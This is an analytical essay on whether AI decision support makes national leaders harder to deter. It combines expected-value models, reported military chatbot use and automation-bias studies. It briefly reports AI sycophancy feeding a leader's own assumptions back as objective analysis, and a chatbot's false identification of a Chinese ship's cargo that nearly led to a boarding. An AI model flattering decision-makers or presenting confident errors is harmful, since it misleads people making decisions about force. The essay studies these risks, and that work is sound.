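# How AI decision support changes whether human leaders can be deterred

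## What it means to deter a leader who takes advice from AI

Deterrence is persuading someone not to act by threatening a consequence they would rather avoid. Governments practise it mainly against other governments. A government might warn that it will answer an invasion with sanctions, a counter-attack or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons, and hope that it never has to. The warning works only if it convinces the person or small group making the decision that going ahead would be worse than holding back. Heads of government have long relied on intelligence officers, generals and diplomats to help them make that judgement. Some of the help now comes from decision support systems, software that gathers information, estimates risks or suggests actions for a human who makes the decision. Many of the newer ones use large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can summarise, answer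 questions and recommend actions in ordinary language. The open question is whether a threat that would have stopped a leader without such software would still stop the same leader with it.

Suppose a leader is thinking of seizing a disputed island, and a neighbouring state threatens to sink the landing fleet. The threat's credibility is how likely the leader thinks the neighbour is to carry it out, so a neighbour that fully intends to fight may still lack credibility. Assurance is the neighbour's promise, stated or implied, not to attack if the leader holds back. A threat without assurance is much less effective, because a leader who expects to be attacked either way gains nothing by holding back. Preemption is striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent, so a leader who preempts goes to war because they believe the threat.

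A leader is deterrable if a credible threat, paired with a promise of restraint if the leader complies, changes the leader's decision. Testing this requires comparing what the leader does under the threat with what the leader would have done without it. If a leader would not have attacked anyway, the threat has achieved nothing, though from outside the result looks the same as successful deterrence. An AI tool that always recommended restraint would therefore make leaders more cautious but no more deterrable, because its advice would be the same whatever the opponent did. Advice that makes a leader more afraid does not necessarily produce restraint either, because a frightened leader may strike first.

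### When a threat makes a leader hold back

A little arithmetic makes these distinctions exact. Let B be the leader's gain from acting if the opponent does not carry out the threat, C the loss if the opponent does, and p the chance, as the leader sees it, that the opponent will. Let S be the value to the leader of holding back. Acting brings B with probability 1 − p and costs C with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)B − pC. The leader holds back when that average is no better than S, which rearranges to the deterrence condition:

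p ≥ (B − S)/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the lowest credibility at which the threat works. The units do not matter as long as B, C and S share them.

Suppose S = 0, meaning that holding back leaves things as they are, with B = 10 and C = 40. The threshold is 10/50, or 0.20. A leader who believes p = 0.30 is above the threshold and holds back, because the expected value of acting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If only C changes, falling to 20, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 0.33. The same leader with the same belief now expects 7 − 6 = +1 from acting, and acts. The leader has come to think the punishment would hurt half as much, though the neighbour's threat and forces are unchanged. Doubling the prize instead, so that B = 20 and C = 40, also raises the threshold to about 0.33.

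Assurance affects S, the value of holding back. If the leader suspects that the neighbour will attack whatever happens, S is negative. With S = −10, B = 10 and C = 40, the threshold rises to 20/50, or 0.40. The leader who believes p = 0.30 now acts, because the expected value of acting is −5 and holding back is worth −10. The prize, the punishment and the credibility of the threat are the same as when the threat worked.

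At extreme values of S, deterrence is either unnecessary or bound to fail. A cautious leader who values the status quo at 12, against a prize of 10, has a threshold below zero and stays at home even when p is zero. If holding back looks worse than the punishment, the threshold passes 1 and no threat of that size can succeed. Between these extremes a threat can work, but only if p rises when the opponent makes one in earnest. Suppose a leader's advisers put p at 0.10 whatever the neighbour does. A leader with a threshold of 0.20 will then go for the island every time, even if not unusually bold, because the neighbour's signals no longer affect the decision. If the advice fixed p at 0.50, the signals would again have no effect, but the leader would always hold back.

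### When fear makes a leader strike first

A leader who fears attack does a different sum. Let q be the believed chance that the opponent will attack, L the loss from being struck first, and F the loss from starting the war. Waiting costs q × L on average and striking first costs F, so the preemption condition is that the leader strikes first if

q × L > F

With L = 100 and F = 60, the threshold is 0.60. At q = 0.50, the leader expects to lose 50 by waiting and 60 by attacking, and so waits. At q = 0.70, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70, and the leader attacks. The calculation includes no gain from attacking, so even a leader who doesn't want the island can start a war over it to avoid a larger loss.

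The threshold is the ratio F/L, so anything that makes a first strike more survivable raises it. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, known as a second-strike capability, are stabilising mainly for this reason. If the leader's estimate of L fell from 100 to 60, the threshold would reach 1 and fear alone could never justify going first.

The two conditions share inputs, so a signal meant to change one can also change the other. Suppose the neighbour puts its navy on alert to show that it means what it says. The leader's p rises from 0.15 to 0.30, above the threshold of 0.20, which would be enough to make the leader give up the island. But an alert also looks like preparation for an attack. If q rises from 0.50 to 0.65 at the same time, it crosses the preemption threshold and the leader strikes first, so a threat that was credible enough to deter has caused the war. The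 message therefore has to include an assurance that keeps q down while the threat raises p, and an adviser who passes on the threat but leaves out the assurance changes the outcome.

All of these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured a head of government's p or q, and real leaders may not weigh averages at all; they get angry, worry about rivals at home, and count losses to themselves differently from losses to the country. Luba Zatsepina goes further and argues that bringing AI into nuclear decisions undermines the stability that rational deterrence theory assumes. Her policy brief appears in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, which came out of a research project funded by Australia's defence department. Her argument is a fair objection to using the two conditions for prediction, but they are still useful for sorting claims. Anyone who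 holds that AI makes leaders bolder should be able to say which quantity it changes, and in which direction.

### What each kind of decision support can change

Decision support covers tools with very different outputs, and they bear on different parts of the arithmetic.

| Kind of support | Typical output | Quantities it can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning and threat assessment | Signs that an opponent is preparing to attack, or is hiding something | q first; also p and S |
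| Forecasting | Likely outcomes, costs and reactions | B, C, L and F; also p |
| Generation of options | A ranked list of things to do | B, C and F, through the option on offer; S, if waiting is not on the list |
| General chat assistants | Answers to whatever the user asks | Any of them, depending on the question |

Warning tools search radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages for signs of hostile intent. Benjamin Zala, in another brief in Erskine's collection, distinguishes the danger of handing military deployments to machines from the danger of AI that informs human decisions, and singles out early-warning threat assessments as a source of the second danger. He is writing about nuclear command, where missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles have already made deterrence more fragile. A false alarm raises q directly. Zala also says the same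 pattern recognition could give a state more confidence that its second-strike forces would survive, which lowers L and therefore the pressure to strike first.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in the same collection, are more hopeful about q itself. They think AI could help leaders notice that an opponent is acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused it. They call this disposition security dilemma sensibility. A leader who reads an opponent's alert as defensive has less reason to expect an attack. Wheeler and Holmes support their view with theory and thought experiments on past crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. This evidence shows that such help is conceivable, but leaves open whether a president in a real crisis would want it or listen to it.

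Forecasting tools estimate how a war would go and what losses it would bring. These are the estimates of B and C that moved the threshold from 0.20 to 0.33 above, and the opponent cannot see them directly. The form of a forecast also matters. *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a Head Topics summary of an essay by a scholar of crisis decision-making, describes the night of 1 May 2011, when Barack Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had substantially the same data but gave different answers. The essay then imagines an AI system that combines their views into a probability of 63.7%. The president would have a more precise number without better grounds for it, and he would no longer see that his advisers disagreed or which indicators each had thrown out. If his threshold were 0.60, that false precision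 could determine his decision.

Systems that generate options shape the choice itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, illustrate this with a targeting cell. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets, and it combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. For each target, it lists a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, limiting the system to aircraft and weapons already in position, and the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. A human authorises the strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that the system has already framed the decision by then.

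A new option can also undo a threat against a head of government without changing anyone's beliefs about the opponent. Suppose invading the island has B = 10 and C = 40, and the leader believes p = 0.30. The threat works. Then a planning tool suggests a limited raid with a prize of 6 and a possible loss of 10. The raid's threshold is 6/16, about 0.38, so if p is the same for the raid, the leader takes it. The neighbour has deterred the invasion but gets a raid instead. A list of options can also do harm by leaving out waiting. If every option is a way of attacking, nobody has worked out S, and the leader compares the attacks with each other instead of with waiting.

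General chat assistants are the hardest to classify because the user decides what they are for. A leader can ask one whether an ally will stay loyal, what an adversary's speech meant, or how a foreign public would react to an invasion. The questions shape the advice, so a leader who asks only about the rewards of acting will get a detailed picture of B and none of C. Language models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, which would push the answer further toward what the leader already hoped. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that this combination could give leaders their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. Human courtiers have also done this for centuries, but few presidents thought of them as neutral.

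### Who uses these systems

By late 2026 there is plentiful evidence that military staffs and commanders use AI decision support, and the United States is the best-documented case. Hindustan Times reported in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy in January 2026 to give three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models at all classification levels. The Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Most of that use is presumably office work, and the number of users doesn't measure how much AI influences decisions about force.

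Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that AI decision support is already used in combat operations, most recently in the war with Iran, and that states increasingly use it in Gaza, Ukraine and elsewhere. They note reports that Anthropic's language model Claude is part of the Maven Smart System, the battlefield intelligence software that Palantir supplies to the US military. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only advise. International pledges of human control over nuclear weapons have a similar limit, since they specify who decides but not what advice that person hears.

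American media reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the January raid on Venezuela that captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Lidovky.cz's *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho*. It remains unclear what the model did there. The possibilities range from summarising intelligence to interpreting satellite images, according to Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск*. The same article cites a statement by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, that AI was helping its forces process very large amounts of data. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping American forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That claim calls for caution because the administration later used it in court to support an xAI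 data centre, as Lidovky.cz reports. Critics at a Washington hearing objected to the speed of such targeting, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. All of these reports concern how to fight a war after someone has decided to start it.

One reported incident comes closer to the choice itself. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board, and the analyst concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were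 in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. The account comes from CNN, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. It rests on unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

The false report changed two terms in the deterrence condition. It made letting the ship sail on look dangerous, which lowered S, and made stopping it look valuable, which raised B. Both changes raise the threshold that Chinese retaliation would have to meet, and China had no way to know that its deterrent had weakened. The case shows that a chatbot's mistake can move up a chain of command in a document that looks ordinary. People did catch the mistake, but late. The reporting does not indicate that the document reached a president.

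There is little evidence about heads of government taking advice from AI. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Asking for the opposite view is a better habit than most. Kristersson named ChatGPT and a French service, and said that other members of his cabinet used AI in their daily work. Min (2025) reported in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that the admission drew a backlash in Sweden. His statement is good evidence that a sitting leader consults a chatbot, but he was talking about running the country in general, not about threats or war.

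In the only reported case involving military force, Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a private Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, *TIME* magazine reported on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok's reply described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the raid the following month, celebrations followed, and officials told *TIME* that he came away thinking Grok was ingenious. The account of the exchange comes from one unnamed official who was in the room, and *TIME* printed no response to it from the White House, Musk or xAI.

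If the account is accurate, the president asked a chatbot about B, since the welcome that American forces could expect was a large part of what capturing Maduro was worth. The question also has some bearing on C, because a hostile population would have raised the cost. Dnes.bg attributes to *TIME* the suggestion that Grok may have persuaded Trump to act. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* is more careful and more convincing. It says that no public evidence shows Grok persuaded him, and that the military had reportedly been preparing the operation for much longer. A leader who has nearly made up his mind and asks a question with an agreeable answer may just want reassurance.

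Influence of this sort is hard to prove even when a decision leaves public evidence. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs, observers worked out a formula that would produce the published rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch treats this as an example of chatbots shaping policy but concedes that it cannot be proved. Decisions about war leave far less public evidence. Government documents do not help much either. Japan's first basic policy on military AI, from July 2024, refers to assisting commanders but, like other countries' policies, contains little about the political decision to go to war.

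Public evidence shows that AI output reaches the staffs who write the briefings, that at least one leader consults chatbots by his own account, and that another reportedly put a question to one shortly before using force. It does not yet include a documented case in which such advice changed how a head of government responded to an opponent's threat. *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that two House Democrats in the United States, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve the president's exchanges with chatbots. Their letter of 28 October also requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November, according to an AFP report that Hohmann excerpts in *Trump and AI*. A transcript would at least show whether the president asked about the raid's possible harms as well as who would approve of it.

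## How far people follow a machine's advice

How far a warning or forecast changes a leader's decision depends on how much weight the leader gives it. Take the disputed island again, with a deterrence threshold of 0.20. The leader's own reading of the neighbour gives p = 0.30, but a forecasting tool puts the chance that the neighbour will fight at 0.05. If w is the weight the leader gives the tool, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its figure outright), the leader ends up believing

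p = (1 − w) × 0.30 + w × 0.05

At w = 0.2, the leader's combined estimate is 0.25, and the leader holds back. At w = 0.6, it is 0.15 and the fleet sails, although the neighbour's words and actions are the same. Giving the tool too little weight can be just as harmful. Suppose the leader thinks the neighbour is probably bluffing and puts the chance of a fight at p = 0.10, while the tool has detected real preparations to fight and gives 0.50. At w = 0.1, the leader's estimate is 0.14, and the leader attacks an opponent who meant the threat. At w = 0.5, it is 0.30, and the threat deters the leader.

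Trust in a machine makes a leader harder to deter only when it does not match the machine's accuracy. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Calibrated reliance is trusting a system as far as its record in that kind of task justifies. Nearly all measurements of these behaviours come from pilots, students and survey respondents.

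### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias tends to develop from good experience with a machine. An operator starts by checking the machine's output against other instruments. The output is nearly always right, so the checks take effort and almost never change anything. The operator checks less often and in time relies on the machine's alert, or the absence of one, instead of looking, which does no harm until the machine fails.

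An automated aid can fail by staying silent or by giving a wrong prompt. In an error of omission, no alarm sounds and the person does nothing, even though other evidence shows a need to act. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because the autopilot raises no alert, even though the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong prompt. The paper cites a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

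In a crisis, a leader would commit an error of omission by assuming that the neighbour's fleet was still in harbour because the monitoring software had flagged nothing. This would keep p too low. A leader would commit an error of commission by ordering a strike because of a false launch warning, even though radar operators reported an empty sky. That error would do harm through its effect on q.

Both errors can occur only when contrary evidence is available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display might help with the weak form but would do little about the strong one.

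Algorithm aversion often begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake. They tend to stop using it, even when it still outperforms them. An adviser who remembers one humiliating false alarm may dismiss the next warning even though it is true. Correcting over-reliance does not necessarily cause aversion, since a person who learns to catch a machine's mistakes can still use its good advice.

### The cockpit experiments

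Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people miss things because they have an automated aid or would have missed them anyway. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, has the fullest figures, and its first study matches the published one. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long, on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched for gauges entering the red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

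Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

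The students who used the aid guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain why they deferred to it. Those who made more errors were also more likely to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility.

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, students without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design. But in the NASA report's totals, students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. By subtraction, the aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about six on the twelve where it failed. If every event counts equally, the aid was worth having. But a head of government might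 face only one or two warnings in a career that really matter, and if a system fails on one of those, being right about the rest does not make up for it.

A more accurate machine can make over-reliance worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures give users a reason to keep checking, which is the reasoning behind training with deliberate failures. A more accurate machine also makes fewer errors, so the total harm may still fall, but users are unprepared for the errors that remain. For example, a government's system could summarise routine intelligence correctly for years before anyone asked it whether a nuclear-armed neighbour was about to attack. Its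 record on summaries would probably increase the leader's trust in its answer, even though that record would be poor evidence that the answer was right.

### Advice from an analyst or an algorithm

The students in the simulator had either a machine's advice or none, but leaders choose between machines and people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both kinds of adviser in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a political science journal in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Five were Western (Britain, France, Sweden, Australia and the United States), and the other four were Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

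Respondents had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an identification, and respondents could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing, and randomised whether its advice was correct.

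Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge with an index that combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI, and experience of using it or programming. Respondents at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with a peak of 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those at the top. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. The type of adviser had a less consistent effect. Respondents deferred most to a thoroughly tested human, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still being tested.

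Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as aversion among the ignorant, automation bias among people who know a little, and sound judgement among the well informed. The switching rates alone cannot establish this, because some of the advice was wrong and a change of answer could be a correction or a new mistake. The rates for the most and least knowledgeable respondents also differ by only four percentage points. A check on accuracy gives better support. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of scorable switches that fixed an error rather than creating one rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, few respondents were at the high-knowledge end of the curve. Three quarters scored below roughly 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people in the sample got both quiz questions right.

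### West Point cadets and civilians

Military training could change these habits in either direction. Soldiers under time pressure might rely on machines more, or their training might teach them when to doubt. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

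The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, at a rate of 0.065 against 0.116. They switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (0.085) than when they described testing as still under way (0.046). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no statistically significant difference to the cadets (0.065 against 0.061). Neither distinction had a significant effect among the civilians.

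The same paper contains other figures that look as if they should match these and do not.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching, in the descriptive tables | 0.23 | 0.14 | Changed answers as a share of all rounds with advice |
| Switching, in the main results | 0.116 | 0.065 | Changed answers on an unexplained basis, about half as large |
| Automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% | Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
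| Automation bias, statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% | Estimated chance of following the AI in easier rounds where its advice was wrong |
| Algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% | No switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice |

The higher switching rates, 0.23 and 0.14, are easier to interpret because the number of observations matches the number of rounds in which someone received advice. Including the rounds without advice, as rounds without a switch, would lower 0.23 only to about 0.20. Counting switches in only one direction, for instance to a wrong answer, could explain the lower pair of rates, but Kahn and colleagues never say that they did this. In both pairs, the cadets changed their minds roughly 40% less often than the civilians. The absolute rates are less trustworthy than this comparison, and 0.065 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that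 an officer will follow a machine.

The aversion figures have a worse problem, because they probably count many cases of agreement as aversion. About half the AI advice was correct, so aversion in 45% of all rounds would mean that people turned down correct advice about nine times in ten. But a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the algorithm, had nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer, so their data do not support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias.

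Their main result, that cadets were less prone than civilians to follow wrong advice, is sounder, but the explanation is uncertain. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, which is close to chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The cadets were still less prone to follow wrong advice after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task itself had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI, but they concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy.

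The cadets' attention to stated confidence is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. In this experiment, advice labelled as extensively tested was no more accurate than the rest, because the researchers randomised accuracy separately, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. In service, that claim would usually be informative and heeding it would be sensible, but a minister who heard it from a contractor would need a way to check whether it was true. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

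### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

The Patriot is an American army air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the errors largely to how the army had organised the crews' work. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target.

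That looks like automation bias, and close to the strong kind, because Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong and still complied with the classification. But the operators had very little time to check anything, and they were doing what the army had taught them. As the West Point study concludes, when an organisation's procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves, the organisation is at fault. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, likewise found a chain of human and mechanical failures. "Over-reliance" describes the Patriot cases fairly if it covers the generals who wrote the guidance as well as the crews.

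On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the shootdown as their example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The official inquiry supports only part of their account.

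The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis worked as designed and collected accurate data. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, which was left to people. The system did pick up the airliner's Mode III transponder code, a kind that civilian aircraft use. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Iranian military aircraft also transmitted Mode III alongside the military Mode II, so the code could not establish that the airliner was civilian.

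Early in the flight, the ship's equipment also gave the crew a misleading cue, a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal appeared only once. An operator had to move the equipment's search area by hand to follow a departing plane, so investigators thought the signal might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared airfield the airliner had just left. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept that label. This part of the incident resembles an error of commission much more than a rejection of the machine.

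The altitude readings fit the 2026 paper's account better. The consoles showed the aircraft climbing, but one operator kept reporting, eventually at a shout, that it was descending towards the ship. The senior air-defence officer did not check the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and considered reliable. He passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, who was watching the gunboats on his own display and had less than a minute to decide. The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone who expects an attack disregards data that do not fit.

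The crew did disregard correct output about altitude, but nobody seems to have judged the console unreliable. They trusted their colleagues and their expectations more, and calling that algorithm aversion stretches the term. The inquiry has its own bias, since the American military was investigating itself and the chairman placed the main responsibility on Iran. Its admission that the ship's recorded data contradicted the crew is more believable because it was embarrassing. Its senior reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. The regional commander thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while the chairman doubted that it would have settled the captain's decision.

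### From operators to heads of government

A head of government is much more like Rogers than like a student in a simulator. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that aircraft identification is work for fairly junior personnel rather than "elites working in the White House". The students could check the advice against a gauge that was always right, and the survey respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check it in the easier half of their rounds. A leader who wants to know whether a neighbour will fight over an island has nothing comparable to check the advice against. An experiment that simulated a nuclear warning comes closer to the leader's problem, but no experiment has tested presidents in a real crisis.

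Higher stakes could make leaders either more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. Leaders also expect to answer for the result, so accountability might reduce careless reliance. But in 2003 the Patriot crews followed the machine, and in 1988 the officers of the Vincennes followed one another. The stakes were very high in both cases, and each group did roughly what it was used to. These two cases suggest that habit predicts what people do in combat better than the stakes do.

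Leaders have large staffs, but more people may not catch more of a machine's mistakes. Skitka tested 144 students, with half of the crews working alone and half in pairs. The pairs followed as many wrong instructions from the aid, and missed as many events that it had failed to report, as the students working alone. Telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference either. Explaining automation bias to them cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. The co-pilots in this experiment were also busy with multiplication problems, and both partners saw the same screen, so a rival foreign ministry and defence staff with separate sources should do better. Aboard the Vincennes, however, one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft,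 and this did not change the decision to fire.

Staff can also hide AI's role from the leader. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, an analyst turned a chatbot's mistake into a standard intelligence report. Anyone higher up who believed the report thought they were trusting an analyst. A reader's trust or distrust of AI has no effect if they don't know AI was involved. Heads of government may most often receive AI advice this way, which would make their staff's habits more important than their own.

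The survey evidence suggests that leaders who consult a machine directly might be near the peak of the reliance curve, since most have used a chatbot or heard a great deal about AI and few have technical training. The peak is only five points above the bottom, though, and participants who thought they were good at the task changed their answers less. People who win national elections seldom doubt their ability to read an opponent. This suggests that a leader may defer to a machine on missile trajectories but overrule it on whether a rival is bluffing, which is the judgment that usually decides whether deterrence succeeds. This is an inference from how survey participants judged wing shapes, not from how leaders behaved.

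Lack of practice is the hardest gap to close. Over hundreds of trials, operators can learn when a system tends to fail. Leaders have no such record for judging how far to trust a tool's advice in a serious crisis, because these crises are rare, each differs from the last, and the outcome seldom reveals whether the advice was good. If a tool estimates a 5% chance that the neighbour will fight and the neighbour fights, the tool may have been wrong or the leader unlucky.

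The leader has one piece of evidence that the students lacked, which is the threat itself. The neighbour has said it will sink the fleet, and may have moved ships to show it. If the leader knows this and sails anyway because the software gives a figure of 5%, that is strong automation bias, because the leader is following the software despite the opponent's own warning.

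## Machine warnings and the fear of being attacked

A reassuring forecast lowers p, while a warning that the neighbour is about to attack raises q, the believed chance of being struck first. In the earlier example, starting a war meant a loss of 60 and being struck first a loss of 100, so the leader waited as long as q stayed below 0.60. Retaliation accounts for much of that 60, so the neighbour's threat to retaliate helped keep the peace.

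Now suppose a warning system raises q to 0.90. The leader now expects to lose 90 on average by waiting, so the neighbour would have to threaten a loss of more than 90 to prevent a strike. That is hard to do because the extra preparations would look like the attack the leader already expects. A promise of restraint would also do little to reassure the leader, who would take the alarm as evidence that the promise was false.

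### From the sensor to the leader

Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile within seconds of ignition. According to Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*, radars and ground stations in the American system use the data to work out the missile's type, path and likely point of impact. They send the result to NORAD, the command that guards North American airspace.

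A missile warning system has to establish whether a signal comes from a missile. It can do this with a classifier, a program that sorts signals into categories. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Classifiers typically give each object a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more real missiles but produces more false alarms. Engineers choose the cut-off long before any crisis, and their choice partly determines how often leaders receive false warnings.

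To estimate the probability of an attack after an alarm, someone has to combine the alarm with how likely an attack was before it sounded. Agahi points out that AI may detect launches well, but judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. For example, a test flight can produce the same plume as an attack. The warning may reach a leader as a single percentage in a briefing, with no mention of the cut-off for raising the alarm or of the sensors that detected nothing.

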